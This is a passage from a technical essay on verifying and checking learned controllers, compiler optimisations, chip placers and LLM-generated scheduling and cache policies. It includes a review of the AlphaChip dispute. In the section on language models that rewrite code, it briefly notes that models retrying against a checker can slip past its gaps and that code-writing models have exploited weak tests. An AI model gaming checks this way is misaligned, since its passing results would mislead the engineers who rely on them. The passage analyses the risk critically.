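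Eliyahu and colleagues also checked Aurora during training. The properties that the final network satisfied already held after the first of seven rounds, and the ones it violated had never held. More training of the same kind would probably not have fixed the violations. The researchers suspect that the rewards heavily penalised a few specific disasters but did little to teach the networks other desired behaviour.

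### Canopy: proof during training

In *C3*, Yang, Saxena and colleagues (2024) run the verifier during training, because an engineer whose controller fails verification afterwards learns that it is bad but not how to improve it. The engineer can only train another controller, which may fail too. They renamed the framework *Canopy* before publishing it at the EuroSys conference in 2026. The figures below come from the 2024 version.

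Canopy retrains Orca, the controller in which a learned model periodically adjusts the classical algorithm Cubic. Both control the congestion window, the amount of data a sender may have in transit. Orca multiplies Cubic's window by 2²ᵃ, where a is the model's output, a number between −1 and 1, so the model can cut the window to a quarter or quadruple it. The Canopy paper reports two faults in Orca. Random errors of up to 5 per cent in the measured delay could make it leave much of a link unused. In another test, on a link with little delay, Cubic proposed a window above 100 and Orca kept reducing it to below 50.

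Each fault led to a property:

- **Performance:** if recent delays have all been in the top quarter of their range, the window must not grow. If they have all been in the bottom quarter, it must not shrink.
- **Robustness:** an error of up to 5 per cent in the measured delay must not change the window by more than 1 per cent.

At each training step, Canopy takes the current network measurements and replaces the recent delays with the range named in the property. It splits that range into five pieces, passes each through the network by interval propagation, and compares the resulting window sizes with the permitted ones. A simple pass or fail would be a poor training signal, because an untrained controller nearly always fails. Canopy therefore scores the share of the proved output range that falls within the permitted range. In the toy example, a proved range of −2.6 to 0.4 is 3 units wide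 and 2.6 of them are permitted, so the score is 0.87. The training objective combines this with Orca's ordinary reward:

total reward = (1 − λ) × ordinary reward + λ × verifier's score

The team set λ to 0.25. With λ at 0, training would produce plain Orca.

Because of how the score is defined, a higher score doesn't always mean a safer controller. If the toy network's range widened to run from −5 to 0.4, the score would rise to 0.93, although the worst case would be no better. The ordinary reward presumably discourages such drastic cuts to the window.

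The team tested Canopy and Orca on 18 artificial and four real recordings of changing bandwidth. They split each range into 50 pieces to get tighter proofs than in training, and counted a step as fully proved only if all 50 passed.

| Property | Steps fully proved with Canopy | Comparison with Orca |
|---|---|---|
| Window doesn't grow at high delay | 50–66% | 2.2 to 3.6 times Orca's share |
| Window doesn't shrink at low delay | 62–71% | 1.8 to 6.5 times Orca's share |
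| Window barely changes with measurement errors | 44–70% | Orca's share was under 5% |

Canopy is clearly better than Orca by this measure, but it has no proof for a third or more of the steps in most of these tests. Some of those steps may still satisfy the property, since the intervals are loose. Each proof varies only the delay and keeps throughput, losses and the other inputs at the values measured at that moment. It therefore covers conditions close to those in the recordings, and an operator can't conclude that the controller will never enlarge its window at high delay. The team also trained a separate model for each property, so these results don't show that one controller can satisfy both.

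Canopy's 95th-percentile queueing delay was 7 to 38 per cent lower than Orca's on links with small buffers and 29 to 78 per cent lower on links with large ones. The two systems used about the same share of the available bandwidth.

### Galileo: a bound for many services

Large websites often consist of dozens of small programs, called microservices, that call one another to answer each request. A learned controller may decide how much processor capacity each service gets or how many requests to admit. *Towards Performance Robustness for Microservices* (Saxena, Vipat and colleagues, 2026) describes Galileo, which gives such controllers a different kind of certificate, an upper limit on the time that 99 per cent of requests should take, even if conditions become somewhat worse.

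Galileo treats each service as a queue. If λ requests arrive each second and the service can process μ, the average time in the queue is 1 ÷ (μ − λ) seconds, and 99 per cent of requests finish within about 4.6 ÷ (μ − λ) seconds. For a service that can process 100 requests a second and receives 80, this 99 per cent limit is 0.23 seconds. If arrivals rise by 5 per cent and capacity falls by 5 per cent, it becomes 0.42 seconds. With changes of 10 per cent, it is 2.3 seconds, ten times the original figure, so a controller that reacts only to current response times has little warning.

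Galileo uses response times because measuring both rates at every service would add a lot of overhead. It fits a curve to recent response times, makes small trial changes to the controller's settings, and estimates how far the curve would shift if conditions worsened. One round of trials takes 210 seconds. If the predicted limit exceeds the operator's target, Galileo replaces the controller's decision with a more cautious one. It also uses the certificates as part of the reward in training.

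The limit is a statistical estimate based on a simplified model, and none of this work proves anything about the controller's neural network. The team checked the limit against more than 12,000 recorded situations. It held in 93 to 97 per cent of them when conditions varied by up to 5 per cent, and in 75 to 93 per cent when conditions varied by up to 20 per cent. The team had already removed periods when traffic changed drastically, which is when an operator would most need a limit.

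The certificates were still useful. With Autothrottle, a learned controller of processor capacity, Galileo cut the share of requests that missed a 100-millisecond target by over 98 per cent on a hotel-booking application and by 49 to 76 per cent on a social network. It used up to 22 per cent more processor capacity. The results were weaker with TopFull, which limits how many requests enter. Missed targets fell by between 0 and 60 per cent, depending on the type of request, but the average rate of admitted requests fell by 40 per cent on one application and 35 per cent on the other. Saxena and colleagues call the drop in admitted requests slight, but a business that had to turn away that many customers would probably consider it large.

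### Schedulers and caches

There is much less work on verifying learned schedulers and caches, and none from 2026 appears to prove properties of the trained network that makes the decisions. Mao and colleagues' proof about waiting times in the Venus scheduler covers the queues around the network and would hold whatever the network did. *vPALs* (He, Yeung and colleagues, 2024) applies verification to a model that predicts how well tasks will run on a cluster. These predictions help the cluster's manager decide whether to move the tasks. *NN4SysBench* (Lin, He and colleagues) provides test problems for verifiers, drawn from neural networks proposed for databases, operating systems and communication networks.

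### The closed-loop objection

Critics can accept every proof above and still doubt that it makes a system safer. Their argument has three premises:

1. The proof concerns either the network's outputs for a range of inputs or a simplified model of the system.
2. Harm arises in a closed loop. Each decision changes the queues, which changes the next measurement, and the kernel and other senders affect the result over thousands of steps.
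3. A network can satisfy the property at every step while the loop as a whole goes wrong.

If all three are true, a verified controller can still do serious harm.

The first two premises are hard to dispute, and Canopy's properties illustrate the third. A controller that never changed its window would satisfy all of them perfectly, because its window would not grow at high delay, shrink at low delay or respond to measurement errors. But it could keep a queue full indefinitely or leave a fast link almost empty. Canopy avoids this only because the ordinary reward still counts for three-quarters of the total.

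Part of this objection doesn't apply to whiRL, because its chains of copies include the loop and it doesn't need an accurate model of the network outside. For Aurora, it lets the next measurements of delay and loss take almost any value. Fewer things can happen on a real link, so if no violation is possible under these assumptions, none is possible there. However, whiRL can also report violations that would never occur in practice.

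The number of steps is a bigger problem. whiRL checked Aurora's fourth property in seconds for up to three steps, but it took hours for seven or eight and timed out after 24 hours at nine. Sage's slow recovery from a drop in bandwidth, which REGUARD exposed, lasted about 900 decisions.

*Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) extends whiRL with k-induction, a method that can avoid this limit. It first shows that nothing goes wrong in the first k steps, then that k good steps in a row are always followed by another. Together these prove the property for runs of any length. The paper applies the method to Aurora and Pensieve but not to DeepRM. Progress has been slow even for robots and power systems, where engineers can write down the physics. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, a 2026 tutorial on such proofs, notes that many earlier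 methods scale poorly or work only for systems with a particular structure.

Other senders are even harder to include. Because whiRL allows almost any measurements, its proofs about how Aurora responds hold regardless of what other senders do. But it cannot express properties about Aurora's effect on them, because its inputs describe only Aurora's own connection. Agarwal, Arun and Seshan show that many of the implicit rules by which senders share a link lead to starvation, in which one sender gets almost nothing. Whether starvation occurs depends on how the senders interact.

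The code that runs can also differ from the network in the proof, because proofs usually assume exact arithmetic while computers round their results. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) addresses this problem for networks that control physical machines.

The objection therefore defeats the claim that a verified controller is safe, but it is a much weaker objection to using verification to find faults. If a controller keeps its sending rate unchanged while half its packets are lost, engineers have a fault to fix, provided those inputs can occur in practice.

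### Who writes the properties

For both whiRL and Canopy, the researchers who ran the verifier also wrote the properties, and a verifier can't check whether a property expresses what its author meant. Yang, Zheng and Chen (2024), in *Reinfier and Reintrainer*, rechecked Aurora's four properties with their own tool and found that the fourth is false, so the network can fail to slow down however long heavy losses continue. The whiRL team confirmed that they had encoded this property incorrectly, which meant Marabou had correctly checked a formula that didn't express it.

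The error was discovered three years after publication, and the whiRL team's release of its code and experiments helped. An operator that does not publish the properties it verifies would have to find such a mistake itself.

An omitted property is harder to notice than a wrong one, because the verifier gives no warning about it. Varying the numbers in a property to see where the result changes can partly remedy this. Yang, Zheng and Chen did this for Aurora's third property and found that the network was certain to slow down at once only when it sent more than about 50 packets for each one that arrived. An engineer who had checked only extreme losses would have obtained a proof without discovering that the network was not certain to slow down at once at 50 per cent loss.

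That method still needs a property to start from. Canopy's properties came from watching Orca fail, and a search like REGUARD's can find other failures. *Improving Evaluation of Heterogeneous Congestion Control Algorithm Interactions* (Ware, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searches for the harm that different congestion controllers do to each other. Its tool, HarmGen, tries combinations of network settings and workloads and keeps varying the ones that cause the most harm. In 300 experiments, it found about as much harm as a systematic sweep found in 3,500. Neither whiRL's properties for Aurora nor Canopy's properties limit harm to other senders. A search like HarmGen's could show whether they need to.

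## Checking each output in compilers and chip design

In compilers and chip design, engineers can often do without proofs about a trained network. These tools produce a program or chip layout that is finished and fixed well before anyone relies on it. Engineers can therefore check each program or layout the network helps produce and reject any that fail, without examining the network itself.

Checking each output works best when a good answer is hard to find but easy to check. A finished sudoku takes a minute to check, no matter who solved it or how long it took them. The method also requires a clear definition of a right answer. Compilers have one, because the compiled program must do what the source code specifies. Engineers can't check a scheduler's choices this way before they take effect.

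### Inlining and register allocation

Inlining can make a program larger or smaller. Suppose a 100-byte function contains a 10-byte call to a 40-byte function. Inlining replaces the 10 bytes with 40, so the caller grows to 130 bytes. If nothing else calls the 40-byte function, the compiler can delete the original, and the program shrinks by 10 bytes. If other functions also call it, the original stays and the program grows by 30 bytes. Real cases are harder to predict because the compiler can often simplify the inlined code further, for instance when the caller always passes the same number.

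Register allocation is hard because a processor has few registers, which are its fastest storage. A typical PC processor has only 16 general-purpose registers. When a program needs more values than that at once, the compiler keeps some in memory and adds instructions to save and reload them. This doesn't change the program's result, but it makes the program much slower if a loop uses one of those values a million times. If the program rarely uses the value, the slowdown is small.

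### How LLVM's inlining network learns

MLGO is the framework that Google engineers use to put learned policies into LLVM. Trofin, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *MLGO*, describe how they trained the first one, for inlining:

1. They collected more than 28,000 pieces of a Google search application, each in the form it has just before inlining.
2. They trained a small network to copy the decisions of LLVM's existing heuristic, which gave it a reasonable starting point.
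3. They compiled samples of the code using the network's decisions, with some randomness added so that it would try new choices, and logged each decision.
4. A training program compared the size of each compiled piece with its size under the old heuristic, and adjusted the network to favour the decisions that had led to smaller code.

Steps 3 and 4 then repeat. For each call, the network receives 11 numbers, such as how many places call the function and how many of the arguments are constants. The reward covers a whole piece of code, because the compiler can't determine the size of any one function until later stages have run.

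After about 12 hours of training, with 100 compilations running in parallel, the network made the search application's machine code 4.95 per cent smaller than LLVM's strongest size setting did. A deeper network, trained by another method for about 150 hours, saved 5.94 per cent. The largest saving in the paper is 7 per cent. Both networks still reduced code size, though by somewhat less, after the software and the compiler had changed over four months.

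Before release, engineers remove the randomness and build the fixed network into LLVM, where it adds about 1 per cent to compilation time.

Trofin and colleagues did not try to make the network's decisions understandable to people. They could do without this because, in their words, "we replace heuristics, not semantics-preserving code". Hand-written code still checks whether each call can legally be replaced with the function's code, follows any instructions from the programmer, and pastes the code in. If the network approved too many calls, the program could become very slow to compile, so LLVM also limits how much each piece of code may grow. If a bad policy holds up a software release, engineers can return to an earlier network or use the old heuristic for the affected file.

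### Comparing the code before and after

All this assumes that the hand-written code has no bugs. Researchers have proved some compilers correct as a whole, but LLVM is very large and changes constantly. *Translation validation* is more practical because it checks the result of each transformation and doesn't require proving the compiler correct. The leading tool for LLVM is Alive2, which Nuno Lopes and colleagues presented in 2021.

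Suppose a compiler replaces a division with a shift, which moves a number's binary digits one place to the right and is usually faster:

- Before: `return x / 2;`
- After: `return x >> 1;`

A tool like Alive2 turns both versions of the code into logical formulas and has a solver search for a value of x that gives different results. If x can't be negative, no such value exists and the change is safe. If x can be negative, the solver finds a counterexample such as −1, and the tool rejects the change and reports that value. Dividing −1 by 2 and dropping the fraction gives 0, but shifting it right by one bit gives −1.

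The new version of the code has to match the old one only where the old one has a defined result. The C language leaves the result undefined when a signed integer grows too large for its storage, so a compiler may replace the test "x + 1 > x" with "true" when x is a signed integer. A programmer who expected the number to wrap around to a negative value would see a bug, but the change is legal.

Alive2's guarantee also has limits. *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (2026) explains that Alive2 handles loops by writing out a fixed number of repetitions. If that number is eight, Alive2 misses an error that first appears on the ninth. It also checks a transformation only for numbers of particular sizes, such as 32 bits, and its solver may be unable to handle large functions. The solver may also give wrong answers. *Modeling Dynamic (De)Allocations of Local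 Memory for Translation Validation* (2024) cites a bug report about an unsound result from Z3, a widely used solver.

Proof assistants such as Lean can avoid the fixed limits on loops and number sizes, but people have usually had to write the proofs by hand. In the 2026 paper, language models automate this work. Lean checks every step of a proof, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote it.

### When a model rewrites the code

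MLGO's network chooses between two legal programs, whereas a language model that rewrites code can output anything, including a program that behaves differently from the original. The correctness of the language model's rewrite therefore depends entirely on checking each output.

*Verified Learning for Compiler Optimization* (2026) describes such a system. Its model, based on Code Llama, learns to postpone calculations until the program needs their results. For example, a program might prepare a long error message before calling a function that rarely uses it. Preparing the message inside the function, only when there is an error, saves work, but this change is wrong if the data in the message could change in the meantime. The model learns from pairs of verified programs. When it proposes a rewrite, Alive2 compares it with the original, and the system accepts it only if it passes. If it fails,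 the model receives the diagnosis and tries again.

The paper describes this as verifying equivalence for all inputs, but that claim is too strong for many real programs because of Alive2's limits on loops and number sizes. A cautious compiler should also reject any rewrite the solver can't decide on, even though some would be correct and useful.

Gaps in a checker are more dangerous when a model can retry until its output passes, because the model will sometimes find an error that the checker can't detect. Training the model on the checker's verdicts could make this more likely. Language models that write code for graphics processors have already exploited weak tests similarly. Even so, researchers are linking models and checkers more closely. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026) cites LLM-VeriOpt, which uses verification to guide a model's training, and T-LLM Compiler,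 which combines language-model optimisation with verification. *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof* (2026) applies translation validation to programs converted from C to Rust.

### What the compiler checks leave out

LLVM improves a program in a series of passes, and the order matters because each pass works on the previous one's output. *The Next 700 ML-Enabled Compiler Optimizations* (2023) connects LLVM to a model that chooses this order. Passes are supposed to be safe in any order the compiler permits, but compiler developers test the standard orders most heavily, so an unusual one may trigger an undiscovered bug and produce a wrong program. Running translation validation on the result could catch the error, within the limits described above. There don't seem to be any published figures on how often learned pass orders expose such bugs.

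Translation validation compares what programs compute and ignores how long they take. A slower program can therefore pass, which usually affects only performance, but in security software timing can reveal secrets. If a password check stops at the first wrong character, an attacker can measure the delay and work out the password one character at a time. A careful programmer prevents this by making the check compare every character, even after finding a wrong one. Both versions give the same answer for every password, so a validator would not detect a compiler rewrite that introduced the leak.

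Translation validation also doesn't ensure that builds are reproducible, meaning that the same source code always produces the same program, byte for byte. Two different programs can both pass the check. Reproducible builds let outsiders rebuild a published program and confirm that nobody has tampered with it. Trofin and colleagues ruled out training the network while the compiler is in use, partly because identical inputs could then give different outputs. With a fixed network, an outsider needs the same version of the compiler, including the network, to reproduce the program. Language models usually choose their output partly at random, so a developer who used one to rewrite code would have to save the accepted rewrites along with the source for the build to be reproducible.

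### Placing the large blocks of a chip

Chip designers begin with a description of what a circuit should do. Software turns this into a list of components and connections, then finds a position for each component and a route for each wire. The components include macros, which are large ready-made blocks such as memory arrays, and standard cells, which are tiny pieces of logic. Ariane, a processor design that researchers often use for tests, has 133 macros and about 100,000 standard cells.

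Macro placement, the choice of positions for the large blocks, affects the finished chip's speed and power use. Google's learned placer, now called AlphaChip, divides the chip into a grid and puts down one macro at a time. Other software then arranges the standard cells in clusters around the macros, and the system scores the layout:

proxy cost = wire length + ½ × density + ½ × congestion

Density measures how tightly the components are packed, and congestion measures how many wires must pass through the same space. One AlphaChip layout of Ariane scored 0.092 for wire length, 0.509 for density and 0.829 for congestion, which gives a cost of 0.761. A lower cost is better, so training uses the negative of the cost as the reward.

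The formula is a proxy for what designers care about, which is the chip's speed, size and power use. Measuring these requires routing all the wires, which takes too long to repeat throughout training. Even the proxy reward arrives only after the last macro is placed, as *Delving into Macro Placement with Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains. AlphaChip therefore needs a great many attempts to learn which positions were good.

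### Sign-off

Before a factory makes a chip, its layout has to pass a set of final checks called sign-off, whatever method produced it. Three of the main ones are:

- **Equivalence checking** proves that the circuit computes what the original description specifies. It does for chips what translation validation does for programs.
- **Timing analysis** adds up the delays along each path to make sure that every signal arrives before the next tick of the chip's clock. If the ticks are 1,300 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) apart and a signal takes 1,388, it is 88 picoseconds late.
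- **Design-rule checking** compares the shapes in the layout with the factory's limits, such as the smallest gap it can reliably leave between two wires.

Macro placement doesn't change what the circuit computes, so a bad placement mainly harms timing, power and routing. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, ran layouts from several placers through commercial routing software. Every layout in their main comparison missed its target speed, including those by human experts. Almost all met the design rules, except layouts of one large design, which had up to 200 violations whichever placer the team used. Engineers would have to fix such problems or slow the clock before manufacture, so a poor placer usually wastes time and reduces performance but doesn't produce a faulty chip.

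### The AlphaChip dispute

In June 2021, Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google reported in *Nature* that their method took under six hours to produce chip layouts as good as or better than those of human experts on all key measures. They also reported better results than the academic placer RePlAce and simulated annealing. Annealing makes random changes to a layout and keeps the improvements, but early on it also accepts some changes that make the layout worse, to avoid getting stuck. Most of the test designs were confidential parts of TPUs, Google's own AI processors. Google released code in January 2022, but outsiders still lacked some of the data and code behind the published results.

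A second group at Google wrote a paper reporting that a better version of simulated annealing beat the learned method. An internal committee declined to publish the paper in 2022, finding that the experiments didn't support its claims. In early 2023, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego published their first replication, in which the learned method also didn't beat existing ones.

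In *The False Dawn* (2023), the chip-design researcher Igor Markov combined the two critical studies and argued that the method was worse than human designers, simulated annealing and commercial software. Markov also argued that the *Nature* paper withheld most of the inputs and some critical steps, and that errors had undermined its integrity.

*Nature* began investigating the paper in September 2023. It also retracted an accompanying commentary by Kahng, who had changed his assessment after new information about the methods came out. A year later the journal published an addendum clarifying the methods but did not retract the paper. According to the Google researchers, an editor told them there was "little that actually needs correcting". *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* (Goldie and Mirhoseini, 2024) announced the addendum, the name AlphaChip and the release of a trained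 network. Critics still wanted results on public test designs. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, told *Communications of the ACM* that "the community has not been able to verify the claims by Google".

The same magazine published a version of Markov's critique in November 2024. The Google researchers Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) replied that month in *That Chip Has Sailed*. They deny any misconduct and object that Markov hadn't disclosed that he co-authored the unpublished Google study or that he worked for Synopsys, which sells competing tools. The magazine has since added a notice that it is investigating the content and disclosures of Markov's article.

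Most of their technical objections concern the 2023 replication. Cheng and colleagues answered them with new experiments in a paper that a peer-reviewed journal accepted in December 2025.

| Objection to the 2023 replication | What the new study did | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The network had no earlier training on other chips | Started from Google's released network, trained on 20 TPU blocks | The TPU blocks themselves are still confidential |
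| Too little computing power | Raised the number of data-collecting processes from 26 to 256, and kept 8 graphics processors | Google had used 512 processes and 16 graphics processors |
| Training stopped too early | Doubled the training rounds to 400 and repeated failed runs | Some runs still failed |
| The tests used outdated manufacturing technology | Added tests for 7-nanometre technology | The full tests used an academic version of it |
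| The commercial rival was newer than AlphaChip | Tried versions 19.1, 20.1 and 21.1, with similar results | Compared the versions on only one design |

Cheng and colleagues consider their computing power sufficient because a later paper by Google researchers recommends the same training setup and suggests that adding data-collecting processes mainly saves time. Their reasoning is sound, though their experiment did not exactly repeat the original. They also left out DREAMPlace, the program Google now recommends for arranging the standard cells, because they wanted to test the method in the *Nature* paper. Their results are therefore stronger evidence about the 2021 claims than about the best system Google could build today.

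### The new results

The team used three designs in three manufacturing technologies, which made nine tests. Simulated annealing had the lowest proxy cost in six of them, and a version of AlphaChip had the lowest in the other three. A commercial placer from Cadence produced the shortest wires in eight. AlphaChip did beat annealing on total lateness, the sum of all the timing delays, in most of the tests. The results for a four-core processor called BlackParrot, in the oldest of the three technologies, show how much the ranking depends on the measure:

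| Placer | Proxy cost | Total wire length | Worst delay | Total lateness | Processor-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, from Google's network | 0.970 | 33.2 m | 230 ps | 1,487 ns | 21,507 |
| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | 28.9 m | 230 ps | 3,013 ns | 896 |
| RePlAce | 1.151 | 26.9 m | 191 ps | 868 ns | 0.3 |
| Cadence | 1.024 | 23.1 m | 144 ps | 356 ns | 2.6 |
| Human experts | 1.263 | 25.9 m | 97 ps | 322 ns | not applicable |

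(The processor-hours count one graphics processor as ten ordinary ones.)

Annealing had the best proxy cost but the worst total lateness, while the human experts had the worst proxy cost but the least lateness. This weakness would affect any program that optimised the proxy, learned or not. The team also compared 30 AlphaChip layouts of Ariane. The rank correlation between proxy cost and final wire length was 0.40, but between proxy cost and total lateness it was only 0.09 (1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none).

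Goldie and colleagues objected to the first version of this analysis, arguing that machine learning often succeeds with proxies that correlate weakly with the real goal. They also pointed out that the replication included only layouts with a low proxy cost. The new version has a similar restriction, which tends to weaken a correlation. These figures therefore suggest that the proxy is a poor guide to which of several decent layouts will be fastest, but they don't show that it is useless for telling a terrible layout from a decent one.

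*How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) notes that good chip placement also depends on factors such as power delivery, and favours learning a reward from experts' layouts.

### What a working chip proves

Google's best evidence for AlphaChip comes from the company's own chips. Goldie and colleagues report that AlphaChip produced 10 layouts in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p and 25 in Trillium, the newest public TPU when they wrote. They argue that Google would never accept inferior layouts in a multi-billion-dollar project just to support a research paper.

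These chips work, so their layouts were good enough to pass sign-off. But sign-off doesn't test whether another method would have done better. A layout with longer wires can pass if its signals arrive on time, and the result doesn't depend on whether the layout took three processor-hours to produce or 20,000. The argument about Google's incentives doesn't settle the matter either, since a company may reasonably use a layout that is about as good as the alternatives.

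In a more relevant blind comparison in May 2020, the engineer responsible for each of 20 TPU blocks ranked anonymous layouts by their final measurements, and a panel of seven experts then reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one leading commercial placer 13 to 4, with 3 ties, and another 15 to 1, with 4 ties. It also came first more often than human experts did. The method was sensible, but outsiders can't examine the layouts, and Goldie and colleagues say software licences prevent them from publishing comparisons with the commercial tools.

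Both sets of results could be right, because AlphaChip may do better on TPU blocks, which resemble its training data, than on the public designs. MediaTek, another chipmaker, has also extended the method, but Google DeepMind reports that it did so "in combination with the industry's best practices", so its experience doesn't show how much AlphaChip contributed. Cheng and colleagues knew of no successful published replication by outsiders as of November 2025. The claim that AlphaChip is generally better than older methods remains unproven on the public evidence, and the best independent tests are evidence against it.

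An auditor can determine whether a TPU is safe to manufacture without settling this dispute, because the sign-off checks are the same whoever is right. But the auditor would have to settle it to determine whether Google should spend money on AlphaChip, because the sign-off checks don't answer that question.

### Checks before an irreversible step

If a learned inlining policy turns out badly, engineers can restore the old heuristic and rebuild the program. But correcting a chip's layout after fabrication means manufacturing new chips, and a layout that wastes power will do so for as long as the chip is in use. Goldie and colleagues write that the TPU team took a long time to trust AlphaChip, even after its layouts had measured better than human ones, because the team couldn't take unnecessary risks.

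The checks will matter more as AI takes over larger parts of the work. *IC-Atlas* (Wong, 2026) tested six AI agents on producing complete layouts from written specifications. Separate programs then checked whether the circuits worked and met their physical limits. Of the digital designs, 25.0 per cent passed, as did 35.2 per cent of the analogue ones. The agents often struggled to repair faults even after a diagnosis, and some lost working versions while trying to improve them.

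With failure rates like these, the checks have to be independent of the designer. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) cites February 2026 product launches by Cadence and Siemens, which both offer AI agents for designing and verifying chips. If an agent misreads a specification and then writes tests based on the same misreading, the faulty design will pass. Equivalence checking will also miss the mistake if the agent wrote the description that the circuit has to match.

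## Policies written as code by language models

Some of the newest scheduling and cache policies are ordinary source code that a language model wrote and an automated search selected. Engineers can read such a policy and check it with the usual program-analysis tools, so they avoid the difficulty of proving properties of a neural network. But these policies depend heavily on the evaluator that scores them, because the search keeps any code that scores well, regardless of why it does.

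### How the search works

Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Barbarians at the Gate*, describe the loop that most of these systems share:

1. A program assembles a prompt from a description of the problem, the relevant code and a few earlier candidates with their scores.
2. A language model writes a new candidate or edits an old one.
3. The evaluator runs the candidate on recorded workloads and scores it. It may also return error messages or comments.
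4. The program stores the result and chooses which stored candidates go into the next prompt.

The loop stops when a candidate is good enough, the budget runs out or a researcher ends it. A search that keeps only its top scorers tends to get stuck on variations of one idea, so many systems also keep some weaker but different candidates.

The evaluator is usually a simulator, because the code of a real database or operating system is often too long to fit in a prompt and a simulator can test a candidate orders of magnitude faster. The search is therefore cheap, and most of the case studies by Cheng's team at the University of California, Berkeley, took a few hours and cost less than $20 each.

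### AlphaEvolve's rule for Borg

The best-known policy of this kind is the Borg scheduling rule that Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found. The rule addresses what engineers call stranded capacity. If tasks have used up all of a machine's memory, for example, its idle processors are useless because no new task can start there.

Google DeepMind's 2025 report on AlphaEvolve prints the rule, which fits in a few lines. Let c be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that a new task would take, and m the share of its free memory. The score is then:

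score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Borg gives priority to machines with higher scores. The first two terms give higher scores to machines with plenty of room. The last two give higher scores to machines with a balanced fit, since m/c + c/m reaches its minimum of 2 only when c and m are equal.

Suppose a task needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory. Machine A has 4 processors and 16 gigabytes free, so c and m are both 0.5 and the score is −3. Machine B has 4 processors and 64 gigabytes free, so m is 0.125 and the score is about −4.9. The rule picks A. On B, the task would have left 2 processors and 56 gigabytes free, and much of that memory might have gone unused.

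Google tested candidate rules in a simulator built from past snapshots of its workloads and machines, then tested the chosen rule on more recent data that the search had not used. Google says the rule recovers 0.7 per cent of its computing capacity, based on measurements taken after deployment, which agreed with the simulator. The engineers had also considered deep reinforcement learning, but preferred the code because it performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy.

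### PolicySmith

AlphaEvolve searched for one rule for all of Google. In *Man-Made Heuristics Are Dead. Long Live Code Generators!*, Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues (2025) propose making a separate rule for each workload. The user of their system, PolicySmith, must supply a template that defines the function the language model has to write, a checker that rejects code that breaks the template's restrictions, and an evaluator that scores the code that passes.

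In the caching test, the function gives each stored item a priority, and the cache evicts the item with the lowest. The search began with two classic rules, one that evicts the least recently used item and one that evicts the least frequently used. In each round, a small language model, GPT-4o mini, wrote 25 candidates, and the two best so far became examples for the next round. The 20 rounds produced 500 candidates, all scored on the same week-long recording of one virtual machine's disk requests.

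The team repeated this for eight recordings, and each winner matched or beat every established policy in the comparison on its own recording. The winners also did fairly well on other recordings. The first beat all the established policies on 48 per cent of the 105 recordings in its collection, though GDSF, an older hand-written policy, had the best average.

### The Berkeley case studies

The Berkeley team tried the approach on 11 problems, using the open-source program OpenEvolve for the main ones. One problem concerns spot instances, spare cloud machines that cost 60 to 90 per cent less than ordinary ones but that the cloud company can take back at any moment. A scheduler has to finish a job by its deadline as cheaply as possible. The best published rule tries to keep the job moving at a steady pace. When the job falls behind, the rule uses any available machine, including spot instances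 that soon disappear, and each switch wastes set-up time.

OpenEvolve found a rule that tracks how long recent spot instances lasted. If instances look short-lived and the deadline allows, the rule waits. It saved 7 per cent more than the published rule on average and up to 16.7 per cent more on individual recordings, while meeting every deadline. The search took 400 attempts and used 30 per cent of the recordings. The final test used the full set, so it probably included some recordings already used in the search.

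Another search was for a faster way to spread the parts of a large AI model across graphics processors. The public code took 540 milliseconds to rearrange them, and an AI company's private version took 19.6. OpenEvolve's version took 3.7 milliseconds and balanced the load equally well. That is a fivefold gain over the private version, although the paper's summary table lists only a twofold one. OpenEvolve's code used the same zigzag arrangement as the private code, which the language models are unlikely to have seen in training. In a third study, on ordering database transactions, the search found the best published algorithm from a random starting point. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the model reproduced it from a paper in its training data.

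These results came from single searches that different students ran with different settings. The follow-up, *Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), was more systematic. It ran three search programs with two newer language models, limited every search to 100 attempts and repeated each one three times. On the spot-instance problem, the published human rule had a cost of 101.7. OpenEvolve had beaten that rule earlier, but this time its rules averaged 112.7 with one model and 107.4 with the other. GEPA, another of the search programs, beat the human rule with averages of 99.1 and 95.7. On CloudCast, a problem about sending data cheaply between clouds, none of the searches improved on the human design.

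A good result from one search therefore shows what the method can find, but it is weak evidence of what an engineer will get from running it once. The team's other main lesson was that solutions are "only as strong as their evaluators".

### Is readable code auditable?

All the Berkeley researchers could readily understand the programs their searches produced. An auditor can do more with Borg's four-term rule than with any neural network. It takes only a few minutes to work out that the rule prefers balanced machines, and to find inputs that need special care. (If a task needed no memory at all, the rule would divide by zero.)

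PolicySmith's first winning rule is also short, and much harder to assess. It begins like this:

- Add 20 points for each time the item has been requested.
- Subtract 1 point for every 300 units of time since the last request.
- Subtract 1 point for every 500 bytes of size.
- If the cache recently evicted the item, add points based on its history. Otherwise subtract 40.

An item of 5,000 bytes with five requests, the last of them 3,000 units ago, and no recent eviction would have 100 − 10 − 10 − 40 = 40 points before further adjustments. The arithmetic is easy to follow. An engineer who had chosen the penalty of 40 might have remembered why it wasn't 60, but here the only known reason is that a candidate with 40 scored best on one recording.

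One of the later adjustments looks like a mistake. It subtracts 30 points if the time of an item's last request is below the 75th percentile of "ages". Judging by their names, this would compare a point in time with a length of time, which makes no sense. The code alone doesn't show whether "ages" holds something other than its name suggests or the rule contains an error that the search kept because the score was good anyway.

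Reading the rules also becomes less practical as their number grows. The PolicySmith paper describes a hypothetical system that writes a new rule whenever its monitoring detects a change in the workload, and keeps the rules in a library. An auditor could read any one of them but would struggle to keep up with them all. It would be better to examine the template, the checker and the evaluator, which stay the same.

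Readable code is easier to audit than a neural network, but the auditor also needs to know the rules of the surrounding system. Some of the worst faults in generated policies could not be detected from the code alone.

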